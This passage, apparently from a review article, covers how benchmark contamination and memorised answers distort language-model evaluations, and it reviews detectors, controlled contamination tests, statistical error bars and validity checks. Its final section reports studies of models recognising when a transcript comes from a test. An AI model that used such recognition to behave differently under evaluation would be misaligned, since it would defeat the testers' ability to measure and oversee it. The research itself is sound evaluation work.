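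The models differ too. Al Nazi and colleagues tested open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, in a language with less training data than English. Their results are a poor guide to GPT-5.4, and the results for GPT-5.4 are just as poor a guide to a small model running on a company's own computers.

Golikov and colleagues also found that a model's own writing can distract it. They asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one answer and graded only the last. Accuracy on that problem fell for all the open models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters, while the commercial models were less affected. Benchmark authors who put several questions in one prompt to save money may therefore be lowering the scores on later questions.

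### Facts hidden in long text

In the simplest long-text test, often called a needle in a haystack, the tester hides one sentence in a long document and asks about it. Models did well on this test early on. Lee and colleagues note that Gemini 1.5, from 2024, could find the sentence almost every time in texts of up to a million tokens.

Later tests make the search harder. BABILong (2024) scatters the facts of small reasoning puzzles through the text of books. If Mary picks up the milk in one sentence and goes to the kitchen in another, many pages later, the model must combine the two facts to locate the milk. RULER (2024) generates several types of task at any chosen length. Some include decoy sentences that resemble the right one, and others require the model to track a value passed from one variable to another.

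NoLiMa (2025) removes the words that a hidden fact and its question would normally share. If the text says that Mara lives beside the Colosseum, the question might be who lives in Rome. Searching the text for "Rome" won't find that sentence, so the model has to know from its training that the Colosseum is in Rome. But the fact about Mara is invented, so the model can get it only from the text.

Recent results suggest that long unrelated text still lowers scores somewhat. When Lee and colleagues added unrelated documents from a RULER task based on HotpotQA, the average score over the 11 tests fell from 77.8 to 70.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 72.0 to 61.1 for gpt-oss-120b. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

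The position of the text matters too. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models often do worse when the needed information is in certain parts of a long prompt. In the study by Lee and colleagues, an old chat did the most harm when it came after the question, because models tended to reply to its last message. An author who always puts the facts in the same place may measure the effect of that place more than that of length.

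Well-known books are convenient background text because they are long and free to use, but a model may have memorised them. If a test inserts a sentence about Elizabeth going to the kitchen into *Pride and Prejudice*, the model may confuse it with what it has memorised about Elizabeth Bennet. The test could also be too easy, since the inserted sentence may stand out to a model that has memorised the novel.

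A benchmark designer can check for remembered content by removing the hidden facts from the book and asking each question again. The correct response is then that the question cannot be answered. To test whether familiarity with the book makes the facts easier to spot, the designer can hide the same facts in a newly written text of the same length and compare the scores.

### Why a memorised answer can survive

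A distractor usually leaves the original question in place. Al Nazi and colleagues deliberately kept every word of the original problems and only inserted new sentences. A model that had memorised one of those problems could recognise it and repeat the old answer, which would still be correct.

Distractors can make a contaminated model look better than one that solves the questions. Suppose two models both answer 90% of the original questions correctly, one by solving them and the other by reciting memorised answers. The added facts sometimes mislead the first model, so its score might fall to 70%. The second never uses the added facts, so its score could stay at 90%. The benchmark's author would conclude that the contaminated model was better at ignoring irrelevant information. The added text might also disrupt recall, and to find out how much, the author would have to train a model on the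 original questions and test it on the changed ones.

The scrambled AIME problems have the same weakness. The prompt tells the model to restore the original text before solving the problem, which gives a contaminated model the exact wording it memorised. The answers to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems were public well before the release of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so recall may account for some of these models' resilience.

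GSM-NoOp and GSM-DC are better protected, but only because GSM-NoOp also changes the numbers and GSM-DC generates new problems. Combining new numbers with a distractor also makes different mistakes produce different answers. If Oliver picks 36 kiwis on Friday instead of 44, the correct total is 36 + 58 + 72 = 166. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis will answer 161, and one that recites the answer to the original problem will answer 190.

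## Testing whether the changes stop memorised answers

A lower score on changed questions does not prove that the change blocked memorised answers, because the new questions may be harder, as some were in GSM-Symbolic. To tell whether memorisation affected the scores, researchers need to compare a model that has not seen the benchmark with a copy that has.

### A controlled test

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, make this comparison in four steps.

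1. Choose a clean model, meaning one whose training data did not include the benchmark, and record which original questions it gets right.
2. Record which changed questions it gets right.
3. Train a copy of the model on the original questions and answers.
4. Record which changed questions the copy gets right.

Two measures compare these records question by question:

Fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, Dˢ))

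Contamination resistance = 1 − H(R(M, Dˢ), R(Mᴰ, Dˢ))

M is the clean model and Mᴰ is the contaminated copy. D is the original benchmark and Dˢ is the changed one. R is a list of results, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, and H is the share of questions on which two such lists differ.

A useful change needs to score well on both fidelity and resistance. Leaving the benchmark alone gives perfect fidelity but no resistance. Replacing its maths problems with history questions would give high resistance but low fidelity, because the test would no longer measure maths.

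The table shows a made-up example with six questions.

| Model and test | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original questions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 3 |
| Contaminated model, original questions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 5 |
| Clean model, changed questions | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 2 |
| Contaminated model, changed questions | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 3 |

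The clean model's result changes only on Q3, so fidelity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. On the changed questions, the contaminated model differs from the clean one only on Q4, so contamination resistance is also 0.83. On the original questions, the two models differ on Q4 and Q5, so resistance is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

Earlier studies relied on total scores, which would be misleading here. The contaminated model drops from 5 to 3, but half of that drop comes from Q3, which became too hard for the clean model as well. The new total matches the true score, the clean model's original 3, only because two errors cancel out. The contaminated model lost Q3, which it could originally solve, and still got Q4 from memory. At the extreme, a clean model could solve Q1 to Q3 on the original test and Q4 to Q6 on the changed one, which would give a total of 3 both times but a fidelity of zero.

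Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, found this kind of cancellation in real results. They studied methods that try to suppress recall while the model is answering, without changing the questions. With one such method, a contaminated Llama-2 model's average success rate on GSM8K was only 2.1 percentage points above the clean model's. But questions on which it still did better than the clean model added 10.4 points to the average, and questions on which it had become worse than the clean model subtracted 8.4. The average gap was 18.8 points when the direction of the errors was ignored.

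### Twenty ways of editing a benchmark

Sun and colleagues applied their test to 20 editing methods, using five benchmarks and ten open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and RepLiQA. ARC-Challenge is a school science test, TruthfulQA includes questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and RepLiQA's questions are about documents that hired writers made up. They started with 14 models and dropped four that failed at least one of three contamination checks.

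The team contaminated each model at two levels. In both cases, the model saw every test question three times. For mild contamination, the team mixed the questions into 20,000 ordinary training examples. For intensive contamination, it trained the model only on the test questions.

GPT-4o made the edits. Sixteen of the methods change a question in ways meant to keep its meaning, such as adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms, reordering the answer options or translating everything into Chinese. The irrelevant-context method only adds something like a meaningless web link before the question. MPA, a combination of edits that changes the question much more, adds background text, rewords the question and its options, adds a wrong option and shuffles all the options. The other four methods produce a new question on a related topic.

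The table gives results for some of the methods, averaged over the ten models. The resistance figures are for mild contamination.

| Method | MMLU: fidelity | MMLU: resistance | RepLiQA: fidelity | RepLiQA: resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| Irrelevant context | 0.948 | 0.885 | 0.996 | 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.773 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
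| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.957 | 0.871 |
| New question requiring analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | Not tested | Not tested |

On MMLU, the light edits barely raised resistance. Irrelevant context raised it from 0.882 to 0.885. MPA raised it to 0.901, but its fidelity was 0.686, so almost a third of the clean models' results changed. For comparison, a model that scores 60% on two unrelated tests would get the same result on 52% of paired questions by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

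Some of MPA's low fidelity comes from damaged questions. For example, MPA added background text that limited the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?" to the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

The methods that write new questions had the highest resistance, up to 0.971 on MMLU, but also the lowest fidelity. One method replaced a question about what hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce with one comparing that reaction with other acid-base reactions. GPT-4o also had to supply the new answers, and an expert found that at least one was wrong.

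Sun and colleagues conclude that no method has both high fidelity and high resistance. They also report that no method significantly improved resistance on every benchmark, but this applies only to the 16 methods meant to preserve meaning. All four methods that write new questions significantly improved resistance on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the only two benchmarks where the team tried them.

On GSM8K, resistance under mild contamination was between 0.739 and 0.768 for every edit, compared with 0.748 with no edit. This is unsurprising, because all the edits were meant to leave the memorised answer correct.

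### Why translation worked on RepLiQA

Translating RepLiQA into Chinese raised resistance under mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966, and translating it into French raised it to 0.954. Under intensive contamination, resistance was still 0.959 for the Chinese version, compared with 0.597 for the unchanged questions. On MMLU, translation into Chinese made no difference.

The models appear to have answered the RepLiQA questions without the documents. Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points from intensive contamination, so its score beforehand must have been 7.1% or lower. Since the facts are invented, a contaminated model could get most answers only from memory. The results suggest that models that memorised answers in English could rarely recall them in Chinese or French.

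Translation had less score inflation to remove on MMLU, because mild contamination raised the models' scores there by an average of about 7 points, compared with 26 on RepLiQA. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so a model only has to recognise the correct answer among the options.

The high fidelity of the translated RepLiQA questions is less impressive than it looks. If a clean model fails nearly every question before and after the change, its two sets of results will largely match, regardless of how the change affected the questions. Even replacing every question with an unanswerable one would then give high fidelity.

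Hou and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with a hypothetical method that makes a contaminated model fail every question. Averaged over all questions, its error was 0.219, lower than the 0.379 for doing nothing. When they grouped the questions by how often the clean model solved them and weighted each group equally, the method's error rose to 0.490, the worst of all, compared with 0.326 for doing nothing. A simpler safeguard would be to report fidelity separately for questions that the clean model solves and questions that it fails.

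### What else lowers the resistance score

Contamination resistance counts every changed result, whether or not memory caused it. In published averages for GSM8K with unchanged questions, 25.2% of results changed after mild contamination, and the average score rose by 11.5 points. Together, these figures imply that about 18.4% of results went from wrong to right and 6.8% from right to wrong. Successful recall cannot explain the results that went from right to wrong. Falcon3-10B's total score rose by only 0.8 points, and it failed about 11% of the questions it had previously solved.

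Results can also change without any training. Hou and colleagues asked the same clean Llama-2 model every GSM8K question twice, with some randomness in its word choice. On 19% of the questions, it was right once and wrong once. Measured this way, even a perfect edit could give that model a resistance of only about 0.81. This does not affect the multiple-choice results of Sun and colleagues, who took the option the model gave the highest probability.

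Sampling many answers reduces the noise. When Hou and colleagues collected two batches of 50 answers to each question and compared the success rates, the average difference between batches fell from 0.190 to 0.041. The same approach would work for fidelity and resistance, but it requires many times more answers.

Real learning also lowers resistance. Training on a science question can teach a fact that helps with another question on the same topic, and training on worked maths solutions can teach a method. One way to check for this is to train the model on only half of the original questions. If results on changed versions of the other half shift as much as those on changed versions of the trained half, memorised answers are not the main cause. This check matters because scores rose on both halves in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments with reworded training questions.

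The study also leaves out the more promising methods. None of its 20 edits used a template to fill in new numbers and recompute the answer, or replaced the people and places in a document with invented ones. Its results therefore provide little evidence about GSM-Symbolic or MemoReason. The closest evidence on templates comes from Gulati and colleagues' deliberate contamination experiment on Putnam problems, which compared total scores. Sun and colleagues also tested models that are small and old by current standards, and larger models might recall a question more easily after rewording or translation.

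### Cheaper checks

Contaminating a model on purpose takes computing power and access to its weights, and it doesn't show whether a particular commercial model has seen a test. Several easier checks give partial evidence.

**Removing the needed context.** A model should not be able to answer a question about a document it cannot see. When GPT-4o was not given the examples, LingOly-TOO's disguised languages reduced its correct answers from 8% to 2%. However, a model may still answer correctly by guessing or using knowledge from its training. A low score does not rule out memorisation either, because the model may need the missing text to recall the answer. This check does not work for problems like those in GSM8K, where the question contains all the context.

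The tester removes one wrong option from a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Wrong options are hard to deduce, so an exact match suggests that the model has seen the question. Sun and colleagues used this check to exclude Qwen2.5-3B. On ARC-Challenge, its guesses had a word-overlap score of 0.67 with the hidden options, while no other model scored above 0.27.

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues tried the check on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026). All three models guessed hidden options correctly much more often on older published tests than on questions the team had just generated. But they also guessed some options in the new questions, which they could not have seen. The team suspects these options followed a pattern. If the visible options are 10%, 20% and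 30%, for instance, 40% is an easy guess. The team also had to leave out questions with long options, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a long sentence exactly even if it remembers the gist.

Benchmark designers can mark changed questions against the original answers, because a model that often gives those answers may be reciting. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) redefined the arithmetic symbols in GSM8K problems, so that 48 + 24 might equal 70. They trained Qwen3-4B to write out its calculation and then state an answer. The stated answer matched the new answer key 0.2% of the time and the original key 42.0% of the time.

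Senatorov and colleagues attribute this to memorised answers, but a model that ignored the new definitions and did ordinary arithmetic would also produce the original answers. When a program carried out the model's written calculations using the new definitions, 44.3% gave the correct new answer. A model that set up the calculations equally well but added and multiplied as usual would match the original key at about the same rate. Checking for the original answer is more informative when the numbers have changed, because calculating 62 + 31 is unlikely to produce 72.

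### Answering without written reasoning

A model that works through a maths problem in writing may reach the right answer whether or not it has memorised that answer. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore make the model answer immediately. With open models, they start the response with the words that introduce a final answer, so the model has to fill in the number. With commercial models, they can only instruct the model to reply with just the answer.

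Some models can do the arithmetic without writing it down, so the test also needs a matched set of new questions. In one original question, a stack of six books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so the average book has 12 × 80 ÷ 6 = 160 pages. The matched question has five notebooks in a 15-inch stack, with 90 pages to the inch, so the average notebook has 15 × 90 ÷ 5 = 270 pages. A model that does much better on the originals than on the matched questions has probably seen the originals.

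The researchers tested two maths models, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5-Math, on training questions from GSM8K and MATH, which both models' developers had used. The control was GSM1K, which came out after both models were trained. The table gives percentage accuracy without written reasoning.

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Reworded, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
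| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0 | Not tested | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3 | Not tested | 22.2 |

Both models did clearly better on questions from their training data than on the matched ones, but neither showed a clear difference on GSM1K. Rewording alone removed only 30% to 43% of the advantage in the three GSM8K and MATH rows. Sun and colleagues also found that light edits worked poorly.

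The team also trained two Qwen models on reworded versions of half the questions in a set. The test detected contamination on that half and found little or no sign of it on the other.

To summarise the evidence, Lan and colleagues convert the p-value of the difference into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. For p-values below about 0.37, the formulas are

B = 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p)

Confidence = B ÷ (B + 1)

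A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence score of about 0.71, and 0.01 gives about 0.89. These are upper limits, and they assume a 50% prior probability of contamination. The score mostly measures how certain the difference is, although the paper says it also measures how severe the contamination is. DeepSeek-Math's 8-point advantage on GSM8K gave a score of 0.993, and its 17-point advantage on MATH gave 1.000. With enough questions, a tiny advantage would also score close to 1.

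The matched questions must be equally hard, and human raters judged that 93 of 100 GSM8K pairs and 94 of 100 MATH pairs were. Small differences in the arithmetic could matter more when a model cannot write out its working, although the GSM1K results suggest that the new numbers were not generally harder. The method for making matched questions works only for numerical problems. A model that can solve both versions instantly would do equally well on both, even if it had memorised the originals. Testers also cannot be sure that a commercial model instructed to answer immediately does no hidden reasoning.

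### Contamination detectors and reasoning models

Many contamination detectors check whether a model predicts a text unusually well. A common measure of a detector's success is the chance that it gives a higher score to a question the model trained on than to one the model did not train on, which would be 50% if the detector guessed at random.

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten contamination detectors on six maths and science benchmarks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on half of each benchmark's questions, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and then applied the type of reinforcement learning that developers use to improve reasoning. In a separate experiment, they contaminated four models that could already reason at length, as the last step of training. The table shows the success rates, in percent,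 of the four detectors that did best in the first experiment.

| Detector | What it examines | After contamination | After further clean reinforcement learning | Reasoning models contaminated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Probability compared with a reference model | 89.1 | 80.1 | 60.4 |
| Loss | Average probability of the text | 75.5 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
| Min-K% | The least likely words | 75.0 | 61.3 | 58.1 |
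| Max-K% | The most likely words | 69.8 | 52.4 | 54.9 |

The last column averages the four reasoning models. (The paper's text gives 58.74% for LiRA, which matches the average of only the first three.)

Reinforcement learning made contamination harder to detect but removed only part of its benefit. The leaked questions had raised the model's average score by 8.8 points. After reinforcement learning on clean data, the contaminated model still scored 5.0 points higher than an uncontaminated model given the same reinforcement learning. The paper reports a remaining benefit of 7.1 points, but it compares the contaminated model with an uncontaminated one that had no reinforcement learning.

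Wang and colleagues trace much of the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the model. Clipping brought the model's confidence on seen and unseen questions closer together. When the team turned clipping off, the success rate of the Loss detector fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

The reasoning models contaminated at the end of training also became more confident about similar questions they had never seen. The detectors compare seen with unseen questions, so they had little difference to detect, even though one model's average score had risen from 48.4% to 60.1%. Part of that rise may be real learning, so the detectors' failure doesn't mean the models had memorised every answer.

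Leaks can also occur during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that existing detectors are unsuitable for these leaks because the training rewards correct answers instead of making particular texts more probable. It proposes comparing a model's original reasoning with its reasoning after a critique, because the two differ more on questions that did not leak.

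The test by Lan and colleagues may work better than the other detectors, since it detected contamination in two models trained with reinforcement learning. But one was an ordinary maths model and the other had its long-reasoning mode switched off, so it is unclear whether the test would work on the reasoning models where the other detectors failed.

Unreliable detectors also weaken the controlled test, which has to start from a clean model. The three detectors that Sun and colleagues used never flagged the same model on the same benchmark. If a supposedly clean model had seen the questions, a good edit would stop some of its memorised answers, and losing those answers would lower the edit's fidelity score.

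A model with public training data is a safer choice because researchers can search that data for the test questions. Hou and colleagues included Pythia-12B partly for this reason. For a new benchmark, any model whose training ended before the questions were written will do.

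## Checking difficulty and realism, and reporting scores

Before blaming memory for a gap, benchmark authors can check for the usual reasons that a change makes questions harder.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or more awkward numbers | 50 + 50 becomes 37 + 63 | Give the model the bare calculation, or a calculator |
| More text to track | A short name becomes a five-word title | Add neutral text of the same length to the original |
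| Ambiguous wording | "Tom told Ana she had won" becomes "Priya told Ana she had won" | Have several people answer without seeing the key |
| Loss of helpful knowledge | Euros become "velars", so the solver no longer knows that one is worth 100 cents | State the missing fact in both versions |

The first example shows why matching the size of the answers is not enough. Both sums come to 100, but 37 + 63 needs an extra carry from the units column. If a model gets the bare calculation wrong, its failure on the full question doesn't show whether it relied on memory.

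In the third example, the rename makes "she" ambiguous. Questions can also be ambiguous before anyone changes them. Nwadike and colleagues cite audits in which fixing unclear questions and wrong answer keys changed models' scores and even their rankings. Fixing such faults only in the changed version creates a score gap unrelated to memorisation, so the original needs the same corrections.

Rewriting can also make questions easier, which could hide contamination by shrinking the gap. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP requires counting and arithmetic based on a passage. Language researchers generally preferred GPT-4 Turbo's edits to the human-written ones because they followed the guidelines better. But the human-written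 edits were harder for the models tested and produced a different ranking of them, so expert approval of a question doesn't show how difficult it is.

### How far variants of one question differ

Variants from the same template can differ widely in difficulty. One GSM-Symbolic template asks how long a cook needs to peel and sauté some food. If she has 90 shrimps, peels 6 a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes, the answer is 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. If she has 180 onions, peels 12 a minute and sautés 45 in 17 minutes, the answer is 180/12 + (180/45) × 17 = 83 minutes. The template allows both variants, and they take the same steps, but the second requires harder arithmetic.

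Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, introduced a way to search a template for the variants that a given model finds hardest. The name stands for "logic-preserving difficulty scaling". The method works as follows:

1. **Collect correct answers.** The model solves variants of the template until the researchers have up to 200 correct solutions. They record the model's average internal state while it writes each one.
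2. **Measure distance.** For a new variant, they calculate how far the model's average state lies from those of the correct solutions.
3. **Search.** A program starts with one variant and changes one name or number at a time, adding some random variants. It picks candidates mostly with a cheap score based on the question alone, then calculates the full distance for those candidates.
4. **Repeat.** The program keeps the 16 variants with the greatest distances and continues from them, for 15 rounds in all.

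The distance is

D = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the average state for the new answer, μ is the mean for the correct solutions and Σ describes how those solutions vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction where correct solutions hardly differ from one another.

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong answer had a greater distance than a right one 80% of the time. The same comparison using how unexpected the question's wording was to the model gave 53%, barely better than chance. An author therefore can't easily tell which variants will be hard by looking for unusual wording.

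Accuracy fell much more on the variants that the search explored than on random variants. Compared with the original questions, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the explored variants and by 9.7% on the random ones. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Mondorf and colleagues also sorted the explored variants into 20 equal groups by distance. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 11% of the hardest group, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 42%.

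These figures show how brittle the models are, but the distance used to measure difficulty depends on the model's own answer, so it partly detects mistakes the model has already made. The search is also designed to find failures, so 17.6% is closer to worst-case than typical performance. The paper suggests reliance on superficial cues and possible contamination as causes, but an uncontaminated model could have hard variants too. The paper also keeps GSM-Symbolic's number ranges, which tend to exceed the original numbers.

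Benchmark authors should draw several variants per template and report how much the scores vary. They should also fix the random seed before running any model. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, choose a set of variants that makes the gap look large or small.

### Testing people on both versions

A human trial can show whether a change makes questions harder for someone who has not memorised them. The organiser randomly assigns each person to the original or the changed version of a question, so that the two groups have similar abilities on average. Nobody should see both versions of the same question, because solving one helps with the other. Each person can still answer the original version of some questions and the changed version of others, which helps separate the person's ability from the effect of the change.

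To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75%, such a trial needs about 1,100 independent answers in each group. LingOly-TOO's trial had only 172 participants, which helps explain its borderline result.

People and a model may show the same drop in score for different reasons. Suppose both lose five points when a document's names change. The people may have confused the unfamiliar names, while the model kept them apart easily but could no longer use what it knew about the real ones. A change can also be hard for models alone. Larger numbers, for example, might cause errors for a model working without a calculator but few for people with pencil and paper.

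Equal drops in percentage points may not mean equal increases in difficulty. Gill and colleagues list accuracy on the original CondaQA questions as 91.9% for humans and 72.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini. If both scores fell by five points, people would make 62% more errors and o3-mini would make 18% more.

Human trials are most useful for finding unfair questions. A clean model is a better comparison for judging the size of the gap, because it processes text and calculates much like the model under test. Its fidelity also shows how many individual results changed. But a clean model is often older or weaker, so a change may affect it differently.

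### Standard errors and paired comparison

As the reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic showed, part of any score is luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to measure this uncertainty. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 84% to 96%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

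A comparison between original and changed questions can be more precise than this suggests, because each changed question has a matching original. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both versions, with these results:

| | Changed version right | Changed version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The model scores 90% on the originals and 84% on the changed versions, a gap of 6 points. If an analyst treats these as two unrelated tests, the standard error of the gap is √(0.09/200 + 0.1344/200), or 3.3 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 12.6, so the gap could be due to chance.

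The paired method uses only the difference on each question, which is zero for the 184 questions where the result did not change. The standard error is then

SE = √([(14 + 2)/200 − 0.06²]/200) = 0.020

The paired method narrows the interval to between 2.2 and 9.8 points, which excludes zero. It removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others in both versions.

How much pairing helps depends on how closely the two sets of results correlate. If both have the same standard error and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

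Averaging several answers to each question also reduces the noise. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds in this example, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

Miller advises against reducing uncertainty by turning down the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, unless the tester wants to study the low setting itself. Removing the randomness makes a model always right on a true-or-false question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it would get right 40% of the time. Scores then vary more from question to question, which can increase the uncertainty.

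### Grouping related questions

The formulas above assume that each question provides independent evidence. Fifty variants of one template do not, because a model that misunderstands the problem may fail most of them. Questions about the same document do not either, since misreading one paragraph can cause several wrong answers.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 templates with 50 variants each, and a model scores 80%. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. If the model always gets either all or none of a template's variants right, the benchmark really contains only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 4 points. In between, the naive figure needs multiplying by

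√(1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of variants per template and r is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. With m = 50 and r = 0.5, the multiplier is about 5, so the standard error is 2.9 points.

Miller found a similar effect in real results. DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. MGSM contains the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and grouping each problem's translations raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

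To combine grouping with pairing, an analyst can calculate the gap for each template or document and find the standard error of those gaps, or resample the data many times and measure how much the gap varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions, rather than single paraphrases, to keep each question's paraphrases grouped. It also cites 2026 research that found standard errors in typical evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small.

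Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Six models form 15 pairs, and if no two models differed, testing each pair at a 5% threshold would still produce 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about their ranking needed both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. A correction is also needed when an author tests 20 models for a familiarity gap and highlights the largest. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can do these calculations.

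A gap that is not statistically significant may still be large. With 100 questions, a real gap of four points could easily go undetected. An author who wants to claim that a model has no meaningful gap should decide in advance the largest gap that would not matter, perhaps two points, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

### Whether artificial tests predict natural ones

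Precise scores are of little use if the questions don't resemble the tasks people use models for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark validity, judges this by asking whether "a person [would] really use a model in this way". Researchers can also check whether models that do well on an artificial test do well on natural tasks.

Evidence from long documents is mixed on whether artificial tasks predict performance on realistic ones. *HELMET* (2024) compared 35 models on texts of 128,000 tokens and found that no artificial task had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with realistic tasks. The simple needle-in-a-haystack test correlated poorly, and tasks with decoys around the hidden fact correlated better. *CoPE* (2026) gives one reason for weak correlations. All the methods it compared were nearly perfect on some artificial tasks, although they differed considerably on realistic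 ones.

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, compared 11 open models' scores on artificial tasks with their average scores on three realistic benchmarks. The rank correlations varied much more widely, from 0.17 for OOlong-synth to 0.70 for GSM-Infinite and 0.95 for the team's own task of finding hidden facts. These figures are imprecise because there were only 11 models. A correlation of 0.70, for example, is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9.

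Scores on artificial questions have correlated well with scores on natural ones in some other fields. *SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether models can spot discrepancies between a scientific paper and its code. Scores on real and planted discrepancies had a correlation of 0.94. The paper recommends using the planted ones to compare models and the real ones to judge how well a model performs.

A high correlation between scores on artificial tests and real work doesn't mean the scores are similar. If every model scored half as high on an artificial test as on real work, the correlation would be perfect, but the artificial scores would badly understate real performance.

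General ability can also produce a high correlation. In *SYNCR* (2026), scores on artificial video puzzles had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with two tasks based on real footage, or 0.78 and 0.87 after adjusting for model size. According to the paper, models that are better with video in general would do better on both the puzzles and the real-footage tasks, whether or not the puzzles measure the intended skill.

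Results from generated and human-written questions can agree for some comparisons but not others. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) studied systems that search documents before answering. The two kinds of question mostly gave the same results for which search settings worked best, but not for which language model did. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions, and the paper suggests their style may have favoured it. Questions can also be too easy to be informative. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), the rank correlation with human-written questions reached 0.92 for one set. In another set, nearly every model scored close to 100%, and the correlation between accuracies was only 0.28.

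Revising a benchmark doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting how models perform on other tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four commonsense benchmarks, on filtered or reworded versions of each, and on eight other tasks that require everyday reasoning. Most of the revised versions ranked the models in much the same order as the originals, and none was consistently better at predicting performance on the other tasks.

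The exception to the stable rankings was WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun or blank refers to. WinoGrande's rank correlation with a test of reasoning about false beliefs was 0.88, but WinoWhat's was only 0.35. This doesn't prove that the rewording was bad, because some of the tasks were small and a contaminated model might do well on several old tests at once. But authors who claim that a revised test is more useful need evidence beyond cleaner questions.

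### When models notice the test

Odd names and implausible situations can reveal that a question is part of a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each was. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an 89% chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The lowest figure was 76%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

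These figures measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider whether they are being tested. The figures also depend on who wrote the transcripts. In one comparison, every model rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use, and the choice of writing model explained 11% of the variation in ratings. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) raises the concern that a model may appear to recognise tests when it is only responding to the format of the prompt.

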